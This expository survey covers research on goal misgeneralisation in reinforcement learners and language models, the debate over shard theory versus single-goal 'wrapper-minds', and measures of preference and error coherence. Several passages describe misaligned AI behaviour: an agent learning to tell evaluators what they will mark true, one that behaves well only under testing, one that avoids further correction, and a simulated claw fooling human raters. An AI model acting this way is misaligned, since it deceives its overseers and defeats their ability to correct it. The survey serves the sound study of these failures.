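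In a later version of the paper, the researchers examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent more closely. The actor chooses actions. The critic predicts future reward, and the training algorithm uses those predictions to improve the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's predictions were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the actor went through and kept moving right. If it had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped there or come back. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both proxies fitted the training levels perfectly, so the levels can't explain why each part learned the one it did.

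### How many training levels must separate the goals

In these first experiments the two goals usually coincided completely, which is rare in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what happens when a few training levels separate them. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended goal. Other levels are distinguishing. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that an agent can earn at most 1 in any level. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training usually stops at a policy that is close to the best, say within ε of the best average score. It can therefore end with a policy that pursues the proxy whenever

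α ≤ ε.

For example, if the coin moves in 1 per cent of levels and training stops at any score within 2 per cent of the best, an agent that never looks for the coin may score high enough to finish training.

Limited resources matter in this result because ε reflects how thoroughly the training algorithm can optimise. Even perfect optimisation may produce the proxy when α is zero. But if α is above zero and training includes every level the agent will later meet, perfect optimisation rules the proxy out, because ignoring the coin always loses the agent some reward. So the argument that more resources cannot help is strictly true only if the training environment contains no distinguishing levels.

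Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds modelled on the earlier mazes. With ordinary training, agents pursued the corner or the keys until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished these proxies from the true goal. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 per cent was enough. Much longer training made the failure slightly less likely in the dish world, which suggests that extra compute helps a little when the data contain some of the right information.

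Selecting the right levels helped much more. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the shortfall from the best possible score there:

regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), maximising over all policies π′.

An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible expected score on the intended goal and the agent's own. In a maze where the intended goal is to reach the cheese, an agent that goes to the corner instead has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner. If a second algorithm keeps choosing levels with high regret, the agent gets more and more practice in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Pursuing the proxy can therefore lower the policy's expected score on the intended goal by at most ε.

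In the corner world, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. The most advanced version could also edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each. It worked in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. Agents rarely score well by chance when chests are scarce, so the algorithm underestimated how much better they could do.

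The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes. If no available level separates the goals, the method works only if the algorithm's edits can create one.

### Questions, trees and photographs

Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure outside reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example contained exactly two unknown variables, and the model asked the user for their values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked "What's 6?" when the user gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

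All ten examples fit both the intended goal of asking only for missing values and the unintended goal of asking at least one question before answering. Gopher was thousands of times larger than the networks in the maze experiments, so size alone does not prevent a model from learning the unintended goal. But the prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, which distinguished the two goals. A model that made better use of this instruction would not have asked a question when no values were missing. A more capable learner may therefore be able to tell goals apart using information that a weaker one has but fails to use.

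Shah and colleagues interpret some well-known errors in image classification in the same way. One system for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to find it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. In a deliberate test, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf was in snow, and it learned to detect snow. Classifiers don't act in the world, so "goals" is a loose term for their shortcuts, but these shortcuts arose for the same reason, which is that a feature irrelevant to the task predicted the right answer in the training data.

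Two goals that call for the same behavior early in training can also call for different behavior once the agent becomes more skilled. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always earned it more reward, so its experience was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. As its skill improved, it cut down every tree in most of its copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

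Many of these examples show only that the failure is possible. Shah and colleagues designed several of them to produce it, and they note that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

### When no training case separates the goals

Varying the training tasks works only for features the designers think to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant may have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever the user prefers. During the pandemic, it might keep booking tables even though it knows the user wants a video call. No training case could have revealed this, because they all came from before the pandemic. Many such conditions stay the same throughout any training set, and nobody can list them all in advance.

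Sometimes designers cannot create the right training case even if they know what it would be. One such problem is how to train an AI system to report honestly on things its developers cannot observe, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check its answers about sunshine directly. The system might learn to report its best guess, or to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies receive perfect feedback, and they give different answers only when the evaluators would later be wrong.

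Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof concerns agents that would act optimally after any change in their environment, so greater competence would not provide the guarantee. But a training method might still produce honest agents nearly every time if honesty were easier to learn than predicting the evaluators.

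Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information after training. Their proprietary algorithm let a CoinRun agent collect images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it rewards. The algorithm used these images to form two hypotheses about what the agent had originally been rewarded for: getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels. A person then looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the correct one. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. The unlabelled images were enough to distinguish the two goals, but a person still had to identify the intended one.

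A language model can sometimes provide this kind of guidance. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo samples of an agent's behaviour in mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. In 80 per cent of queries, the model identified that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the agent's attempts in mazes with the cheese in other places. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used it to continue the agent's training in the original mazes.

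This improved performance when the cheese was moved in seven settings and made no difference in three, including the one where the cheese was always in the corner. In that setting, a reward model that correctly favoured cheese would still have rewarded going to the corner every time, so a better reward could not correct the agent without different mazes.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models. Alignment midtraining is an extra stage before final training, meant to shape how a model generalises from that training. The researchers used final training data that fitted two different motivations, then tested the models in situations where those motivations called for different actions. Midtraining influenced which action the models took, but it worked best when the final training already fully specified the intended behaviour, and it did not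 reliably make up for gaps in that training.

### Which goal a learner picks

Shah and colleagues accept that their account does not predict which goal an agent will learn when the training data fit two goals equally well. They attribute the outcome to chance and to the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others.

Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy more often when it is simpler, achieved more often, or much easier to predict than the intended goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, can reach the end of a level by moving as far right as possible, without recognising a coin. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

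Chance can strongly affect which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) revisited a later version of the colour experiment, in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They trained 100 agents in small mazes with the same procedure, varying only the random seed, which set each network's starting parameters and the mazes it saw. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but a few had no preference. With a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

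The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would be drawn to a green line, while one that used the red channel would not. In tests on a plain black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. These agents had the same capacity and trained on mazes from the same source, so neither limits nor the environment explains why they differed.

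Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trains a single large model could get an equally unusual result without knowing it.

The features that a network learns most easily also matter. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than colour did, the reverse of the apparent pattern in the earlier experiments. They could nevertheless predict many of the agents' preferences from their training histories. In their model, training on a target raises the values of its features until the whole target reaches a fixed value:

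w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Here φ lists the target's features, w₀ and w describe the agent's preferences before and after training, and 1/τ is the fixed value. The matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another.

In the simplest case, the network learns every feature equally readily and confuses none of them. A target with two features then raises the value of each by half of the shortfall. If the fixed value is 10 and the agent starts from zero, the results are:

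| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red ring | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts learning about red rings, so it has less to gain from learning to value rings. It ends up preferring a black cross to a black ring, although rings were its most recent target. Brown and Young observed these effects in their trained agents, where shared features became stronger and existing values slowed the learning of new ones.

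The order of training mattered less than this example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted preferences almost as well as the full model. The full model had 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Most of the parameters describe what this particular network learns readily, so predicting a goal required information about the network as well as its training environment.

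### The missing experiment on network size

Limits can matter through these biases even when the training data fit both goals. The CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue the coin, but moving right was easier to learn. Its proxy may therefore be a heuristic value even though the network had spare capacity. By contrast, the bird that could not see its worm had too little memory to do well by pursuing worms directly.

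Koch and colleagues expect greater capacity to help when the intended reward is hard to predict. A coin on a screen is easy to recognise, so their experiments could not show this benefit. A reward based on something like a user's long-term interests would be a better test, since a small network might be unable to represent those interests.

None of these researchers varied network size while keeping the environment fixed. Brown and Young used one architecture with 4.8 million parameters, and Shah and colleagues left the effect of scale to future work. No published study of goal misgeneralisation appears to have made this comparison. The evidence that compute limits matter little is therefore indirect, mainly the success of small changes to the training levels.

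CoinRun would be a good place to run the experiment. Researchers could train networks of several sizes, with many random seeds for each, and vary how often the coin moves. If the coin never moves, a larger network gets no more information than a smaller one about which goal the designers intended, though it might have different biases. If the coin moves in 1 per cent of levels, a larger network might learn to pursue it even if a smaller one does not. The researchers would also need to compare networks that had reached the same training score, because a larger network might do better simply by getting closer to the best possible policy.

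## The case that trained systems have no single learned goal

Some researchers think training usually leaves a system with many tendencies, each active in the situations where it used to earn reward, and no single objective behind them. The bird that seeks variety and the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level each seem to have one goal, even if it is the wrong one. But the CoinRun agent gives the researchers' view some support, because its critic had learned to value being at the wall while its actor had learned to move right. If most trained systems are like this, their failures in new settings may look like inconsistency instead of skilful pursuit of a proxy.

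### What reward does to an agent

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained agent optimises. The training process uses reward to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the agent may never observe or represent the reward itself. Training could still produce an agent that pursues reward, but this would be one of many possible outcomes.

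Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, builds on this argument. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Suppose a household robot earns reward for keeping a kitchen tidy. It might learn to stack plates when it sees dirty ones, to move out of the way when a person walks in, and to return to its charger when its battery runs low. None of these tendencies refers to a tidy kitchen. When a person stands beside a pile of dirty plates, the first two conflict, and the stronger one determines what the robot does.

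Limited compute is one reason to expect agents to have no single learned goal. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps faces 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to compare, so it has to rely mostly on cached heuristics (rules it stored because they worked before) and can plan explicitly only occasionally. But an agent that relies on heuristics may still have a single goal. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning still plays most openings from memory.

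Proponents of the view on AI safety forums also argue that the agent may not have a single goal, because training selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward and the agent can therefore learn many correlates of reward at once. The same ambiguity between reward and its correlates let CoinRun's levels fit two goals.

### The dispute over wrapper-minds

A wrapper-mind is an agent with one fixed goal that governs everything it does. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum essay, accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development and that simple heuristics often work as well as explicit planning. It argues that training still pushes agents towards a single goal.

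Let R be what the training process rewards. In a narrow environment, a collection of heuristics can score well on R. In a more varied environment, pursuing any proxy will sometimes score poorly on R, and training will correct the agent when that happens. With enough variety, the only agent that needs no more correction is one that represents R and works out how to achieve it in each new situation. The essay adds that some situations will leave the agent with few resources or a slim chance of success. Pursuing any other goal would waste resources in those situations, so training should gradually remove it.

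In the comments, the essay's author argues that limited memory pushes an agent towards a general goal. In a sufficiently varied environment, the agent needs more heuristics than it can store, so it has to generate new ones as it goes. Training should then favour a generator whose heuristics serve R.

In a reply in the same comments, a commenter objects that the essay conflates how an agent is organised with what it pursues. An agent could have a single fixed goal that merely correlates with R, and also understand that it must score well on R for now. It would behave in training exactly like an agent that wanted R, so training could not favour either one. More varied training would teach it more about R, but it could use this knowledge without caring about R, just as a student can learn what an examiner rewards without coming to value it. The commenter also sees no reason why the generator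 should control the agent. A collection of shards could use it in unfamiliar situations, store the new heuristics and carry on as before.

The commenter's most serious objection is that the argument is circular, because whenever an agent fails to pursue R, a defender can say that its training was not varied enough or that selection was too weak. The essay's author replies that a generator which worked against R would reduce the agent's reward from the start, so training would remove or redirect it. The commenter doubts that training would have time to do this, because an agent with such general abilities might soon be able to avoid further correction.

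Neither side ran an experiment. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds, agents stopped pursuing a proxy once enough training levels separated it from the true goal, which supports part of the essay's case. But each world had one known proxy, and an agent that behaves well across many levels could have either a single goal or a larger set of tendencies. The essay also predicts that real training will stop short of a pure wrapper-mind, which makes its claim hard to refute. It does suggest, however, that if training favours a single goal, more capable models should make choices that fit together better.

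### Larger models and more consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report such a trend. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made each model choose the one it preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

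P(x is preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a score into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking.

The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

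Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the ranking inside the networks. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity as it reads a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the networks hold information about the ranking, but probes alone cannot show that the networks use it to choose. Brown and Young's maze agents also made choices that fitted a ranking, despite using a small network, so such rankings do not require a large one.

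Forced choices may make a model's preferences look stronger than they are. A model with no preference still has to pick an option, and a weak association with the wording could lead it to pick the same one each time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that added a neutral option to choices between saving people of different nationalities. GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison.

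### Better versions of the same option

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this to test whether models' rankings extend to new cases. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set, made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of these series after several checks. Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, producing 3,000 sequences of seven win rates. A sequence passed if the win rate never fell as the statement improved.

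| Model | Sequences that passed, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but their choices often didn't follow that order when they compared the versions with something else. Size did not predict consistency either. The middle model in the GPT-5.4 family did best, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed about as often as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so these results do not isolate the effect of size.

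A sequence fails the test if it has even one small dip, although most sequences rose overall. But a model that always chose the same option, regardless of the statement's strength, would pass every time. This leniency may explain some of the apparent benefit of reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but lowered the share of sequences with a statistically clear upward trend. Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, also had unusually flat win rates.

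The results varied by subject, which fits the view that models have tendencies that depend on context. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of sequences about saving lives and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. A single set of values could still produce this pattern if it were clear about lives and vague about freedom.

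### Preferences that do not motivate

A goal should also affect how hard an agent works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven language models. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of choices not used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes one near the bottom.

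Judges who did not see the promises preferred the work done for the better-liked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work. When they were told to make a strong effort, they produced the preferred version 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its work.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But they did respond when the researchers promised to fund something harmful. Judges then preferred their work to work with no promised outcome only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that they expected developers to have trained models against. A shard theorist would expect the models to respond to these causes, because a familiar kind of harmful request could activate a learned reluctance even if the model's wider ranking of outcomes did not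 affect its writing.

Larger models' choices therefore fit a ranking better when the question format stays the same, but the ranking carries over poorly to altered options and other tasks. This counts against treating fitted utilities as the goals of a wrapper-mind. It does not rule out other goals, including a general aim of doing whatever the user asks, which could explain why direct instructions worked and bribes did not.

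### Mistakes over repeated runs

Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes instead of preferences. Having split a fixed model's error over repeated runs into bias and variance, they calculated

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

adding up over all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means that the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and a score of 1 means that all of its error comes from scatter. The score describes the kind of error, not the amount, so a model can make fewer mistakes and still get a higher score.

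The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all well behind today's best systems. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), using ten different sets of worked examples with three answers for each. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, where unit tests checked the results, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

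Hägele and colleagues found that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the model reasoned longer or took more actions. They call this their "most robust finding". Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for the question's difficulty, but a question might still allow only one plausible short argument and several plausible long ones.

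Longer reasoning is probably not harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason longer than it usually did on that question, which may mean its reasoning had gone wrong.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but it rose or stayed level on the hardest because bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

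### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model has the wrong objective or pursues the right one badly. Hägele and colleagues therefore trained networks to imitate a simple program that searches for the lowest point of

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the valley around it. The program moves downhill in steps of equal length. The networks, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position. The researchers then ran each network from 4,096 starting positions, using its own predictions to take 2,048 steps from each. Bias measured how far the average end point was from b, and variance measured how widely the end points were scattered.

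Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Unlike the studies of goal misgeneralisation, this experiment varied network size while keeping the training data fixed. It suggests that a small network's errors may be consistent, while a larger network's errors are mainly random.

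However, the training data contained only one target, so a small network that ended up in the wrong place had no proxy to pursue and was probably bad at predicting steps. RobertM (2026) makes this objection in the forum critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* and concludes that the experiment is almost no evidence about misaligned superhuman systems. A commenter replies that the order of learning still matters, because many accounts of AI risk expect systems to become good optimisers before they acquire the right objective.

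Hägele and colleagues suggest two reasons why inconsistency might persist as models grow. A language model produces a long series of steps, and small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. They also argue that very few possible systems of this kind behave like optimisers of a fixed objective, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces ones that do, and that AI companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that pursue long tasks.

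The paper also includes an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey had 15 participants, four of whom only drew up the lists, and it measured people's impressions, so it provides little evidence about how trained networks fail.

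### Wrong objectives and wrong rewards

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further:

bias = bias from training + bias from specification.

Bias from training is the gap between what the model does on average and what the training objective rewards, as when a CoinRun agent ignores the coin. Bias from specification is the gap between the training objective and what the designers intended, as when the simulated claw fooled its human raters.

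The researchers assume that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, so their results are no reassurance about systems whose training rewards the wrong thing. When the reward is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error in very capable models, as other errors shrink towards zero. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

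The method also needs a known right answer, so it cannot measure hidden goals or behaviour on open-ended tasks. The benchmarks do not deliberately break a regularity of the training environment, as moving the coin does, so a system could show low bias on them and still have learned a proxy that would fail elsewhere.

### Problems with the ratio

Graham and colleagues found that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. When each answer is a single letter, the ratio is roughly

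answers that differ from the model's usual answer / answers that are wrong.

Two equally consistent models can get very different scores. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, because its only error is the one time it departs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once scores 0.125. Hägele and colleagues got similar trends using another measure, the Brier score, but the Brier version has the same problem, giving about 0.89 and 0.11 for these two sets of answers.

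An invented example shows how this could affect a comparison of sizes. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions many times. Each model always gives the same wrong answer on some questions and is usually right on the rest.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Questions usually right | 50 | 90 |
| Error rate on those questions | 20% | 5% |
| Expected wrong answers per 100 | 60 | 14.5 |
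| Expected departures from the usual answer per 100 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Approximate error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The larger model departs from its usual answer less than half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high. This is because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes, so occasional lapses make up a larger share of its errors.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions and on GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less often, even on questions where Hägele and colleagues report rising error-incoherence.

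The original ratio still shows that a capable model's mistakes on these tests are often lapses from its usual right answer, which do not look like pursuit of a wrong goal. But the ratio cannot support the broader idea that intelligence makes behaviour less coherent. In a reply to RobertM, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team's revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

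Random behaviour can also serve a consistent goal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would vary its moves. A model that deliberately behaved well during tests would show none of the bias that its real goal might later cause. RobertM thinks this possibility undermines any reassurance from the results. The commenter who defends the paper replies that capable systems with wrong goals should tend to fail consistently, so finding mostly inconsistent failures is at least weak evidence against such goals.

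### Contradictory answers after narrow training

The main experiment by Graham and colleagues gives a clearer case of a system without one stable goal or character. They wrote 175 questions on which a coherent model should have little reason to contradict itself, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. From the share pₖ of answers in each group, they calculated the entropy

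H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

and used eᴴ as the effective number of positions. If a model always takes the same position, this number is 1. If it divides its answers equally between two positions, the number is 2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when researchers asked it to describe itself. Another version, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often named Hitler when asked who it was, but was just as likely to do so when a user asked "Who am I?" It had learned to bring up Hitler in many contexts without consistently playing him.

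Other researchers use such models to study how an AI with bad goals would behave, so this inconsistency may limit what those studies can show. The two most inconsistent models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the effect. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the two models where this was tried. Training on one narrow kind of example therefore seems to produce a less consistent set of tendencies than ordinary training does, which agrees with the wrapper-mind essay's emphasis on variety.

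### Telling inconsistency from a proxy

Shard theory does not quite predict scatter across repeated runs, because a tendency that depends on context should produce the same behavior whenever that context recurs. The kitchen robot might ignore dirty plates whenever a person is present and wash them whenever it is alone. In thirty runs with a person in the room, it would make the same mistake each time, which Hägele and colleagues' method would count as bias. The inconsistency would appear only when someone compared the two situations.

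In a small comparison of this kind, Graham and colleagues asked models 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. When a model's answers varied a lot, most of the variation was among answers to the same phrasing. This looks more like noise than like different tendencies in different contexts. But a tip or a threat is a small change, and nothing suggests that training had taught the models to answer differently when offered one or threatened.

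A system with a good goal can also make inconsistent mistakes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, proposes that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or may act without looking for information it needs. Only in the remaining cases would its values be at fault. The post suggests repeating the important information just before the agent decides, or giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more. If either step fixes the mistake, the agent's values were probably fine. The post predicts that these steps would resolve most failures but does not test this.

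A system trained on many kinds of task may have several weak proxies that favour different actions in an unfamiliar situation. Most known examples of goal misgeneralisation, such as the maze agent that kept going to the corner, look like consistent pursuit of one proxy, but researchers designed many of these examples to contain one strong proxy.

Averaging over many runs can help distinguish an unreliable agent from one that has learned a proxy. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If an agent's errors in a changed environment cancel out over many runs, it has probably become unreliable. If the agent still heads for the corner on average when the cheese is elsewhere, a proxy is the better explanation. Averaging can also make a system safer when its actions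 are reversible, but it can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a database on one run in thirty.

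## Does less capacity tie a learner more closely to its training environment?

Limited capacity could make a learner either more or less dependent on its training environment. When Binz and colleagues penalised their networks for complexity, some relied on a single cue, and a learner that can use only one cue will do badly wherever that cue stops working. But limited capacity also keeps a learner from memorising the answer to each training case, which would not help it with new cases. The learner has to find a rule that covers many cases instead, which is more likely to work elsewhere.

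Researchers have observed both effects. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the general rule takes more or less capacity than the alternative.

### Remembering urns and counting balls

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice between storing cases and learning a rule in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In the simplest task, the network sees a sequence of balls from an urn and has to predict the type of the next ball. Each urn holds a different mixture of types. The researchers generated all the training sequences from a fixed set of randomly chosen urns. They varied the number of urns in this set, which they call the task diversity, D, from 4 to 4,096. They then tested the networks on the training urns and on new ones.

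There are two good ways to do this task. The memorising predictor stores the training urns and works out which of them the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor ignores the training urns and counts the balls. In general form,

M(next) = Σ p(w | sequence so far) · f_w(next), adding over the D training tasks,

G(next) = ∫ p(w | sequence so far) · f_w(next) dw, over every task that could have come up.

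Here f_w(next) is the probability that task w gives to the next item, and p(w | sequence so far) is the probability that task w produced the sequence. For the urns, the memorising predictor gives ball type k a probability proportional to

Σ_d w_d(k) · Π_j w_d(j)^(n_j),

where w_d(j) is the share of type j in urn d and n_j is the number of balls of that type so far. The generalising predictor needs only the counts. After n balls of m possible types, it gives type k a probability of

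(n_k + 1) / (n + m).

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent, and the rest of the balls are blue. Four draws from the first urn produce three reds and a blue. The memorising predictor gives a 94 per cent probability that the draws came from the first urn and a 76 per cent probability that the next ball is red, which is close to the true 80 per cent. Counting gives only 67 per cent. Now suppose that 100 draws from a new urn with 60 per cent red balls produce 60 reds. The memorising predictor gives a probability of almost 100 per cent that these draws came from the first training urn, so it still predicts red with a probability of 80 per cent, while counting gives 60 per cent.

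The second task is linear regression. The network sees points x, each with a value y that equals w · x plus noise, and has to predict the value of the next point. The weights w come from one of D lists. The memorising predictor averages the training lists according to how well each fits the points so far:

ŵ = Σ_d p_d w_d, with p_d proportional to exp(−Σ(y − w_d · x)² / 2σ²).

The generalising predictor is ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y contain the points and values seen so far and σ² is the noise variance.

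In the third task, the network sees a series of noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, and then an unlabelled item that is a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor compares this last item with all D items from training and ignores the series. The generalising predictor compares it with the items in the series, so it can copy a label it has never met before. Both give label 1 a probability proportional to

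Σ exp(−a‖q − b·v‖²), adding over the items v with label 1,

where q is the last item. The constants a and b depend on the noise and differ between the two predictors.

### How the strategy changes with diversity and training

In all three tasks, the networks behaved almost entirely like one of these predictors or a mixture of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues placed each network h on a scale from 0, where it matches the generalising predictor, to 1, where it matches the memorising one:

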